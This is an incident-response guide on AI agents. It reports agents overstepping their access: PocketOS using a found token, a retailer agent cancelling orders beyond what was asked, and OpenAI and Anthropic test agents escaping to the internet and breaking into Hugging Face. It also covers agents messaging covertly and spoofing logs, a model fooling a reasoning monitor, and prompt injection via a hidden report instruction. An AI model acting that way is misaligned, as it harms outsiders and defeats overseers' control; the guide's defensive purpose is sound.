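To restore the data, the team needs to know whether any credential the agent could reach could have deleted or altered the backup. Crane advises keeping backups outside the blast radius of the data they protect. Loading the backup into a separate copy matters because customers will have kept placing orders since it was made. PocketOS also had a problem outside its database, because its payment company, Stripe, was still billing new customers whose accounts were missing from the restored version. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks.

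In the last step, giving the agent a narrow token is not enough if a broader one remains on the same machine. The PocketOS agent used a token it found in a file, which nobody had given it for the task. The team should search for stored keys and replace those that allow more than their purpose requires. Crane also points out that written rules against destructive commands were already in place. An agent can ignore such rules, so the system receiving the command has to refuse it, delay it or ask a person.

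### Clearing out the wrong sofas

Suppose a manager at the furniture retailer asks an order agent to "clear the discontinued Alder range". The manager wants 12 products hidden from the website. The agent hides them at 14:00, then starts cancelling all 240 open orders for Alder sofas. At 14:25 a customer phones to ask why her sofa isn't coming.

The engineer stops the agent after 150 cancellations, which saves the other 90 orders. The agent's summary lists the hidden products, the cancellations, the refunds and the emails to customers, but the warehouse's records also show requests to recycle 30 rolls of fabric. The order system sends these requests automatically whenever an order with fabric set aside for it is cancelled. The warehouse has already shredded three rolls, so the engineer phones and stops the rest.

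| Completed action | Class | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| 150 orders cancelled | Reversible | Restore their status from a backup |
| 110 refunds waiting to go out at 15:00 | Reversible until 15:00 | Cancel them at the payment company |
| 40 refunds already paid | Compensable | Ask customers whether they still want the sofa and will pay again |
| 150 cancellation emails sent | Compensable | Send a correction and an apology |
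| Two rolls of the retailer's own fabric shredded | Compensable | Order more and tell the customers about the delay |
| One roll of a customer's own fabric shredded | Permanent | Phone her, explain and offer compensation |

At an average of $800 a sofa, the waiting refunds total $88,000 and the paid ones $32,000. The team has 35 minutes to stop the waiting refunds, so one person does that while another is still compiling the list. Restoring the orders is less urgent because the backup will still be available at 16:00, but the corrections should go out before customers buy a sofa elsewhere.

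The latest backup dates from 13:00, and customers have placed 60 new orders since. Restoring the whole database would erase them. The team loads the backup separately and copies back only the status of the 150 cancelled orders. It then checks each one against the payment company's records, so that no customer gets both a refund and their order. The team sends different emails to customers whose refunds went through and those whose refunds it stopped.

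The customer's fabric came from her grandmother's curtains. Paying her may be fair, but it won't replace the fabric. A team that relied on the agent's summary might not have learned of the loss until she asked for the fabric back.

The retailer removes the agent's permission to cancel orders in bulk before putting it back to work. The agent can still hide products and cancel one order at a customer's request, but the order system now holds any cancellations beyond five an hour until a person approves them. The warehouse also waits two working days before recycling fabric and never recycles a customer's own fabric without a phone call. Holding the fabric takes up shelf space, but it also protects customers when an employee cancels the wrong order.

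## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face learned from the incidents disclosed in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face disclosed incidents in which agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing for hacking ability reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems. One of those organisations was Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. All three companies published detailed accounts of their response, and later corrected or extended them. These incidents are much better documented than those involving PocketOS, Replit and Kiro, which outsiders know mostly from users' posts, press reports and statements by companies defending themselves.

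### Three timelines

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | From 26 May, agents reach the internet without permission; 11–13 July, they break into Hugging Face | From January, in four separate tests | 11–13 July |
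| First signal | Late May: a team notices the internet access | 21 July: OpenAI's disclosure prompts a search | Week of 13 July: an AI-assisted monitor connects suspicious events |
| Recognition that an AI agent was responsible | 27 June for activity inside OpenAI; 20 July for Hugging Face | 23–24 July | By 16 July, without knowing whose agent |
| Containment | 5 July: takes a server offline, but resumes tests on 7 July; 19–20 July: stops the tests | 23 July: stops all hacking tests | By 16 July: closes the way in, rebuilds machines and replaces credentials |
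| Notice to those affected | 20 July: tells Hugging Face | 27 July: contacts three organisations | 16 July: advises all users to replace their access tokens |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July | 16 July |
| Later corrections | 28 July: four accounts on other services; September: more websites | By September: a fourth incident and a different explanation | Late July: a fuller timeline |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discovered the harm to outsiders through its own alerts. Anthropic started looking because of OpenAI's disclosure. When OpenAI read Hugging Face's disclosure, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had taken any of OpenAI's data.

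### The warnings at OpenAI

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages through an internal server, and others using the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a hacking test and also found the agents' messages, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

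The agents' activity then overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. The next day OpenAI opened an incident and found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. The team took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the route they had used. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC that night.

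The team rightly kept the evidence and removed the access it knew about, as the playbook for a compromised agent recommends. But it treated the event as a server fault and restarted agents that still had the same reason to look for a way out. OpenAI says the leaders of the July response didn't understand that agents had been communicating, or why it mattered, although other staff had twice seen them do so. The technical report concludes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have".

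OpenAI connected its case with Hugging Face's almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the sequence from a conference talk by OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found among the agents' files, and Hugging Face replied that it already had. The technical report adds that one of OpenAI's server names and an outside account also appeared in both investigations. Two teams can describe the same attack so differently that neither recognises it, so it helps to exchange exact details such as credentials, account names and addresses as early as possible.

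The clean-up also took longer than OpenAI first thought. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff had reported that every system running the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and stopped another version of the model. An inventory of running models would have made missing a version less likely.

### What the outside investigators examined

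OpenAI brought in METR, an evaluation organisation, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, to investigate. According to Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files to one another, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The first data were incomplete, and METR (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied a broader set on 15 and 16 August.

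Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did in the week of the attack, but it doesn't cover the missed warnings in May and June or the response from 19 July. OpenAI remains the main source for those.

### How the known scope grew

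Hugging Face was the only outside victim that OpenAI named in its post of 21 July. A week later, OpenAI (2026) updated the post to add four accounts on four other services. Agents had used two of these accounts in the attack and had only read data in the other two. The update also mentioned a few accounts that agents had used in other tests.

More cases came to light after the August report. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes agents leaving messages for one another on a German wiki. It adds that Reuters, drawing on six independent investigators, identified ten more websites that agents used in the same way, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site. The agents filled these sites with something like spam but didn't hack them.

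Adding these incidents together would be misleading, because a break-in at a platform and a stray comment on a chemistry site have little in common except their source. OpenAI told ITPro that it was reviewing the more severe cases first and had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face incident. That order makes sense for a response team, but it leaves outsiders to discover the smaller cases, and the teacher had no reason to suspect OpenAI. A company can reduce the surprise by listing in its first notice which logs it has searched and which it hasn't.

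### Hugging Face's 17,600 actions

Hugging Face's later report covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, grouped into about 6,280 clusters, according to skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That is an average of about 163 actions an hour for four and a half days. At one minute per action, an analyst would need about 293 hours to review them all, or more than seven working weeks.

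Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that its staff had to connect thousands of weak signals across several systems, while thousands of failed attempts obscured the ones that worked. Failed attempts show what the attacker was looking for, but a team containing an attack should start with the successful ones, which will appear in the receiving systems' own logs.

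Hugging Face used a language model to sort security alerts, which helped flag the compromise. Later, a group of language-model agents read the attacker's log, rebuilt the timeline and listed the credentials involved. By the company's own estimate, this took hours instead of the usual days. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI contributed to the later report, so the two companies' accounts aren't fully independent.

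The defenders lacked several things they needed:

- A commercial model that would do the analysis. The ones they tried first refused, because the log contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house.
- The attacker's identity. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an agent was responsible but not which model it ran on, so it had no developer to call.
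- A complete record of their own. They reconstructed the actions from logs the agent had left on a code sandbox, a service for running programs in isolation, and could count only what they recovered.
- Possibly, fast alerts at weekends. The agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

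### Searching old logs for missed incidents

In a retrospective log review, a team searches the records of past sessions for incidents that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic began one on 23 July, covering 141,006 test runs in which a model could have had internet access. By the next day it had found three incidents across six runs, or about one affected run in 23,500. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations. Neither had noticed the intrusion, so without the review there might never have been a response.

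All the incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left internet access open. The risk was far higher in those tests than elsewhere, so the figure of one in 47,000 doesn't measure how often agents break into systems. Anthropic explains in its later assessment that, to save time, it had an AI agent search for the relevant transcripts, and the search missed a set from runs that also had internet access. In August, staff collecting files for METR came across that set, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

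Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. People couldn't have done the second stage, because at two minutes per transcript it would have taken more than 300,000 hours, or about 150 years of full-time work.

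A search like this can fail in several ways:

| Weak point | What it could miss |
|---|---|
| Choice of records | Incidents in files that nobody thought to include, like the one from January |
| First filter | A session that reached the internet but left no address in the text |
| Review by a model | Harm that the agent's own reasoning explains away |
| The records themselves | Actions that an agent hid or misreported |

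The third weakness appeared in practice when Anthropic tested several monitors on the incidents it had found. One kind, which reads a model's reasoning, missed the case that worried the company most. In that run, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true.

Evidence on the fourth is mixed. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. OpenAI says its agents tried to tamper with their records, but that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its monitors. The two statements may concern different things, since an agent can add misleading text to a log without altering its other entries. Either way, investigators also need records from other systems.

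Finding the four known incidents again is weak evidence that the search works. A search that caught only 47 per cent of incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), and the designers of this search already knew what those four looked like. A team can test its search more strictly by adding invented incidents of different kinds to the logs. It needs dozens of them, as it does when testing a repair.

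### Anthropic revises its explanation

On 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well the models' behaviour matches what people want from them. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, and Anthropic said this led them to mistake real companies for part of the exercise.

By September Anthropic had changed its assessment, and it now describes the models as reckless and says they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It concedes that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. Agents' explanations of their own behavior raised the same problem in the PocketOS and Replit cases.

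Reruns helped to change Anthropic's view. Investigators restarted the models from points in the original transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence. Mythos 5 still attacked when they made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, an internal research model had stopped by itself after identifying its target as real, which Anthropic first reported as a hopeful sign. In most reruns, that model continued the attack. A single good outcome may therefore be luck, and companies should be slow to cite it as proof that a model is safe.

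The first disclosure was still useful, since it came a week after the search began and the affected organisations needed to know what the agents had done. But the company could have left the reasons for later.

### Thirty minutes to decide

OpenAI's new monitors read models' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something of concern. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour. If the responders can't confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

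The new rule reverses the default that applied on 27 June, when staff received a genuine alert but let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the test if the alert counted as severe.

The rule could also have limited the damage on Sunday 19 July. The first alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets. A pause at 12:33, half an hour after the alert, would have stopped the agents about two hours before they read the secrets, provided the responders had known which tests to pause.

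The published evidence that the companies have carried out their promises is thin:

| Promised change | Status the company gave | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: monitor the reasoning of its stronger models in all training and tests with tools | Required since August | Its own test on records of the incident |
| OpenAI: pause after 30 minutes of doubt | Expected of responders | Its own statement |
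| OpenAI: stop tests automatically if nobody answers a page | In development | None yet |
| Anthropic: monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen | In place | Its own test, in which they caught the incidents reliably |
| Anthropic: requirements for partners that test models without safeguards | In place | Its own statement |
| Hugging Face: page someone within minutes on any day | In place by 16 July | Its own statement |

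OpenAI's technical report lists its improvements under "Changes made", but describes several as still in development. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had tuned the monitors it used in its investigation to recognise this kind of behaviour, so a good result on the same incident is little evidence of how well monitoring would work in the next one. No independent check of OpenAI's changes appears to have been published.

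Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an extendable eight-week investigation, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own findings.

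### What an ordinary company can use

*What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a client note from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, says that two disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern but do show that the risk is real. The conditions were unusual, though, so the furniture retailer needn't expect its support assistant to break into another company. The developers were testing how well the models could hack, with some safeguards off, and OpenAI gave some agents far more computing effort than its customers can buy. In OpenAI's experiments, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses.

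Some parts of the response are also possible only for a model's developer. OpenAI could lock away the main model and stop training its successors. Anthropic could examine a model's internal activity for signs that its stated beliefs weren't its real ones, although this gave only weak evidence. A company that rents a model can't do any of these things, and may not be able to see the model's full reasoning.

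The retailer can plan for agents that get stuck. The 198 of 898 test tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. In Anthropic's fourth incident, ITPro reports, the model had made its own task impossible by mistake and tried to abandon it, but the command to do so didn't work. It then looked for another way to finish. If a customer asks the retailer's refund agent to refund an order that doesn't exist, the agent needs a way to hand the request to a person, and someone should test that it works. Repeated failed attempts at one task are also worth an alert.

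A smaller company has a simple way to avoid missing warnings as OpenAI did. Any employee can record odd agent behavior in a shared list, which one named person reads every day. Before restarting an agent, that person should be able to explain both why it misbehaved and how the team closed the route it used. If nobody can explain why it misbehaved, the team should restart it with less access than before.

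The retailer can also review its logs, as Anthropic did, whenever another company discloses a failure that the retailer might have had too. With 20,000 sessions a month, 2 per cent of which change a record, it would have 400 to check for changes that no customer requested. At two minutes each, one person could read them all in about 13 hours, without relying on a model to choose which ones matter.

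## When to involve model providers, affected parties and authorities

Some of the records the furniture retailer needs after an incident are on its model provider's servers. Some of the people harmed may not be its customers, and some authorities expect a report within hours. The team therefore has to decide whom to contact while it is still finding out what happened.

### Three companies and one shipment

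Japan's AI Safety Institute describes a hypothetical manufacturer with an agent that reads outside reports, plans production and orders shipments. An instruction hidden in one report makes the agent ship goods in the middle of the night, and no one notices until they are gone. The model's developer says the model is normal, the agent's supplier blames an "unexpected command", and the manufacturer has too little information to find the cause.

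The Coalition for Secure AI proposes a division of responsibility that helps to explain these answers. Providers are responsible for the model's robustness, its safety training, the servers it runs on and its standard guardrails. The organisations that build and use applications control the prompts and other text the model receives, filter its output, monitor compliance and detect incidents. The retailer therefore can't count on its provider to notice an incident. The hostile text came from a document, as in the institute's call-centre example, so finding that the model is healthy does little to identify the cause. The division doesn't settle who is to blame, because a model that follows instructions in a report it was only supposed to read also has a robustness problem.

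Asking each company for particular records is more useful than asking whether its part works, which will produce the same three answers. The developer can supply the model version and perhaps the exact input it received, the supplier can show how its code assembled that input, and the manufacturer can recover the report as the agent read it. In the institute's version of the story with the better outcome, the command appears in the logs of the manufacturer's agent.

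### What only the provider can supply

| What the provider has | What it can tell or do for the retailer | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Server-side records | Show whether someone else used the retailer's key, and from where | They expire, and some customers ask the provider to keep none |
| History of changes | Say whether the model, its filters or its settings changed | The provider may keep the details confidential |
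| Control of accounts | Suspend a stolen key or an attacker's own account | Suspending the retailer's account also stops its assistant |
| Reports from other customers | Say whether the same hidden text has appeared elsewhere | It may have to withhold names and content |

The records are the most urgent. Under its standard 2025 terms for developers, OpenAI kept abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days, and approved customers could arrange for it to retain no content. In the recall-page incident, a customer complained two weeks after the attacker edited the page. If the retailer had then investigated alone for ten days, the earliest records would have had at most six days left before deletion. On the first day, the team should ask the provider to preserve its records, even if the team doesn't yet know whether it will need them.

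A provider can also change a model or its filters without changing the name that customers see. The retailer can check for this by replaying a fixed set of saved inputs in a test copy of the assistant. If the assistant obeyed hidden instructions in 2 of 50 runs on Friday and 20 of 50 on Monday, with the same prompts, documents and software, something has probably changed at the provider, though only the provider can confirm it.

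The retailer should call its model provider at once if someone may have stolen its key, if harm continues after it has withdrawn the assistant's tools, or if the assistant's behaviour changes and the team can't find the reason. It can contain the forum-post incident without help, so it can turn off the edit tool before calling.

### Finding the right channel

The main providers publish separate routes for reporting security flaws and unsafe model behaviour. OpenAI takes security reports through a programme on Bugcrowd, and Anthropic through one on HackerOne. Both platforms connect companies with researchers who find flaws. Microsoft takes security reports through its Security Response Center, and Google through its Bug Hunters site. For unsafe behaviour, OpenAI has a feedback form and Anthropic has an email address.

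These channels are better suited to researchers reporting a flaw than to customers in the middle of an incident. The staff who read them may not be able to look up the retailer's account or suspend its key, so the retailer should also open an urgent case through its own support contract. If the retailer rents the model through a cloud company, that company's support desk may be the only one obliged to answer.

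According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risk, developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI must give downstream developers, users and third parties clear channels for reporting incidents. Signatories must also look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases.

### What to put in the message

A provider that handles millions of requests can't do much with a message that the assistant "went rogue on Saturday". For the weekend incident, the retailer could send this:

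| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Request identifiers | The codes the provider returned with the model calls in all 41 sessions, in an attached list |
| Times | First known change on Saturday at 22:14:04, with the time zone |
| Model and settings | Version 4.1, the account, the region and the settings for randomness |
| Harm | A stranger may control 41 customer accounts; the edit tool is now off |
| Action wanted | Preserve all records for these requests, check for use of the key from other addresses, and say whether the model or its filters changed since Friday |
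| Reply | The incident commander's phone number, and an answer needed by 15:00 |

The request identifiers matter most because they let the provider find the right calls without searching by customer name. The retailer has to log them before an incident, since the provider may not recognize the retailer's own session numbers.

The message should leave out passwords, keys and customers' details. The planted paragraph should go in a separate file with a clear warning, because the provider may use a language model to sort its support requests. The attacker who targeted Cline could exploit that kind of setup.

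### What the contract should settle

The Coalition advises organisations to define incident roles in their contracts with cloud services, model providers and makers of the software that connects them. For the retailer, the main terms would be these:

- an emergency contact who answers at night, and a time limit for a first reply
- how quickly the provider must report an incident on its own side
- which records it keeps, for how long, and how fast it can preserve or hand them over
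- how much notice it gives before changing a model, and whether customers can stay on the old version
- who may suspend the service or a key, and how the other party gets it restored
- permission to share the provider's findings with authorities, customers and outside investigators

Notification deadlines add up when several companies are involved. If the model's developer has 48 hours to tell the supplier, and the supplier has 48 hours to tell the retailer, the retailer may hear four days after the developer noticed. The retailer may have no contract with the developer, so its supplier has to promise to pass on questions and evidence in both directions. A small customer on standard terms can't negotiate most of these terms, but it can read them beforehand and keep any evidence the provider won't.

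A contract can also settle who answers for an agent's actions. Japan's AI Safety Institute points to the model law on automated contracting from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose. Under Article 8, the other party can't rely on an action if the system's user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. If the retailer's agent sold an $800 sofa for $8, the buyer probably couldn't insist on the price.

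The institute warns that this could leave customers with the loss, because a court might decide that they should have expected unpredictable behavior from AI, as everyone knows it can occur. A model law also binds nobody until a country adopts it. The retailer could avoid some disputes by stating in its terms which offers a person must confirm.

### Telling people who can still protect themselves

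If affected people can still limit the harm, the retailer should contact them before it finishes its investigation. In the weekend incident, the 41 customers need to know that a stranger may be in their accounts. The team must reach them by phone or at the email addresses saved in a backup, because an email to the address now on file would go to the attacker. The notice should say what happened, what the customer should do, what the retailer has done and whom to call.

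Sometimes the affected organisation has no relationship with the company responsible. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

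A first notice can be short. It needs to give the times, the affected system, the credentials or addresses involved and a person to call, and to separate what the sender knows from what it suspects. Many organisations publish a security contact in a standard file on their website. If there isn't one, the country's cybersecurity agency can often pass the message on.

### Which reporting duties apply to whom

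Laws written for AI mostly put reporting duties on the companies that develop it, while data-protection and sector laws are more likely to bind the organisation using it. The table shows these duties as of early December 2026. GDPR is the EU's data-protection law, NIS2 is its cybersecurity law for important sectors, and DORA is its law on digital resilience in finance.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status |
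|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organisation that decides how to use the personal data, often the deployer | A data breach, unless risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware | In force |
| NIS2 | Medium and large organisations in listed sectors, and some smaller ones | A significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month after that | In force through national laws |
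| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A major technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of awareness; updates follow | In force |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
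| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developer of frontier models | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | Starts in January 2027 |

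Under GDPR, a company that only processes data on the retailer's behalf must tell the retailer about a breach without undue delay, and the retailer then tells the authority. The retailer must normally also tell the people affected if the breach puts them at high risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline for reporting to the authority from 72 hours to 96 and requiring those reports only for high-risk breaches, so teams should check the current text before relying on either figure.

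The AI Act uses "provider" more broadly than most contracts do. A company that builds an assistant on another company's model and runs it under its own name can be the assistant's provider, while the other company is the model's provider. The retailer could therefore have a provider's duties if it built a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants. An organisation that only deploys such a system must immediately tell the system's provider about a serious incident, and then tell the authorities.

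The Act defines a serious incident as an event or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). The law firm notes that industry has criticised the wording as vague. Fundamental rights include data protection, so a leak of customer details could arguably count.

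The current official text of the European Commission's *Article 73* allows a company to send an incomplete first report and complete it later, so uncertainty about the cause is no reason to miss a deadline. It also requires a provider to inform the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. Withdrawing a tool should rarely conflict with this rule, but a team that wants to retrain the model to see whether the fault disappears should first save the old version and notify the authorities.

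Amendments published in July 2026 moved the obligations for the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act to 2 December 2027, and those for AI covered by existing product-safety law to 2 August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Many companies had expected these duties in 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the Commission's guidance on Article 73 to apply from 2 August 2026, and Meghnagi and colleagues, writing that month, still treat 2026 as the year the rules become binding. Listed systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 fall under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk requirements, so a company with such a system should take legal advice before assuming that the delay covers reporting.

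The reporting duty for general-purpose models already applies. Under the code, developers have 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days. Reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

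California's definition is narrower. It covers death or injury from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the known cases of agents escaping from tests has clearly met this standard, and that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such escapes. The retailer's own duties in the United States would come mainly from state laws on data breaches, which differ in what they cover and how quickly companies must act.

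### A clock for the weekend incident

Suppose the 41 customers live in Ireland and buy from the retailer's Irish subsidiary. One complains at 09:00 on Monday. At 10:30 the trace confirms that a stranger has been receiving her password resets. The last column shows how the reporting deadlines would change if a bank's assistant had done the same thing to 41 account holders.

| Time | Retailer | Bank |
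|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:10 | Withdraws the edit tool | Does the same |
| Monday 10:30 | Knows of a data breach, so the 72 hours start | The GDPR and DORA clocks both start |
| Monday 11:00 | Asks the model provider to preserve records | Does the same |
| Monday 13:00 | Has tried to reach all 41 customers | Has done the same, and classifies the incident as major |
| Monday 17:00 | No report due | First DORA notification due |
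| Thursday 10:30 | GDPR notification due | GDPR notification due |
| Thursday 17:00 | No further report due | DORA update due, if the first notice went out at 17:00 on Monday |
| A month after the update | No further report due, unless the authority asks | Final DORA report due |

An authority might argue that the retailer should have known from the complaint, so a careful team would aim for 09:00 on Thursday. NIS2 probably doesn't apply to a furniture shop, but it might if the retailer also ran an online marketplace for other sellers. A significant incident would then need an early warning by 10:30 on Tuesday.

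None of the AI laws adds a deadline for the retailer, because a support assistant that edits addresses isn't normally a high-risk system and the retailer doesn't develop frontier models. If the assistant gave advice on wiring a lamp and a customer died, the retailer might still have no duty under Article 73, but the provider of a model with systemic risk might have ten days to report under the code. The provider might learn of the death only from the retailer, which is another reason to send it a precise account quickly.

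Organisations should work out these categories before an incident occurs. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend mapping each AI system to the notification rules within the first 30 days of a preparation programme. They also warn that an AI incident naturally has at least four owners: the security team, the AI platform team, the application's owner and the privacy or legal office. One of them needs to be responsible for deciding when the notification period starts and recording why.

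### Disagreement over what counts

Several incidents involving OpenAI's agents tested the European reporting threshold in 2026. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it filed no formal report about its agents' activity on the software registry RubyGems or on a German-language website they had used as a message board. Independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw at RubyGems, but OpenAI said it couldn't confirm this. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report narrowly.

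Even in the Hugging Face case, the duty to report is disputed. Fischer and Presta doubt that the case fits any of the Act's four types of harm. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding. A company that is unsure can send a short report stating that it doesn't concede a duty to report. If it decides against reporting, it should record the facts it relied on, since those may change.

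A report can also lead to more questions. The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where the EU was affected, and how the companies changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A team can save time by recording these details as it works. Not reporting an incident doesn't keep records private. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents that included material on safety incidents, although no federal law clearly required the companies to report.

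### Sharing what nobody has to report

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025) explains how AI developers, providers and users can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities. It has checklists of what information to provide, and participants can mark how widely CISA may share it. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies and other governments, then coordinates with those who may be at risk. The playbook creates no new legal duty, and sharing information under it doesn't replace legally required reports.

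CISA meant to update the playbook over time but does not appear to have revised it, and there seem to be no published figures on how many AI incidents companies have shared through it. The playbook's legal basis is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some liability when they share threat information. The Act lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November only temporarily, so a company should confirm that the protection is in force before relying on it.

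After the weekend incident, the retailer can share the wording of the hidden paragraph, the forum account that posted it and the outside domain without naming any customers. These details could help another company search its own documents within minutes. The Coalition for Secure AI observes that privacy rules often discourage sharing because reports take work to anonymise, so the retailer should keep these details separate from customer records from the start. It can send them to CISA, to an information-sharing group for its industry and to the company that runs the forum software. It should report any flaw in the model itself to the provider first, so that the provider can fix it before attackers read about it.

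## What surveys and tabletop exercises show about readiness

Surveys give a rough idea of how many organisations have tested their response plans. Exercises let an organisation find out whether its own plan works, including whether anyone answers the model provider's emergency number at 3 a.m. In a tabletop exercise, a team discusses its response to an invented incident while a facilitator reads out new facts. In a live drill, staff carry out part of the response on real systems or a test copy.

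### Three surveys

Most figures on readiness come from organisations that sell help with it. The most useful recent figures are in Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) and a survey by ISACA, a professional association for security and audit staff. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) describes the ISACA survey.

| Survey | Who answered | Result | What the sponsor sells |
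|---|---|---|---|
| Grant Thornton | 950 senior business leaders in ten industries, February–March 2026 | 20% have a tested AI incident response plan | Advisory services |
| Deloitte | 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries, August–September 2025 | 21% have a mature model for governing autonomous agents | Consulting |
| ISACA | More than 1,800 security professionals, published September 2026 | 8% regularly run AI incident exercises; 64% never have | Training and certificates |

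Many of Grant Thornton's respondents may not know whether anyone has tested a plan. Only 234 of the 950 worked in IT, compared with 390 in operations and 313 in finance. On another question, technology chiefs were five times as likely as operations chiefs to say their workforce was ready for AI. A different mix of jobs could therefore change the results even if readiness stayed the same.

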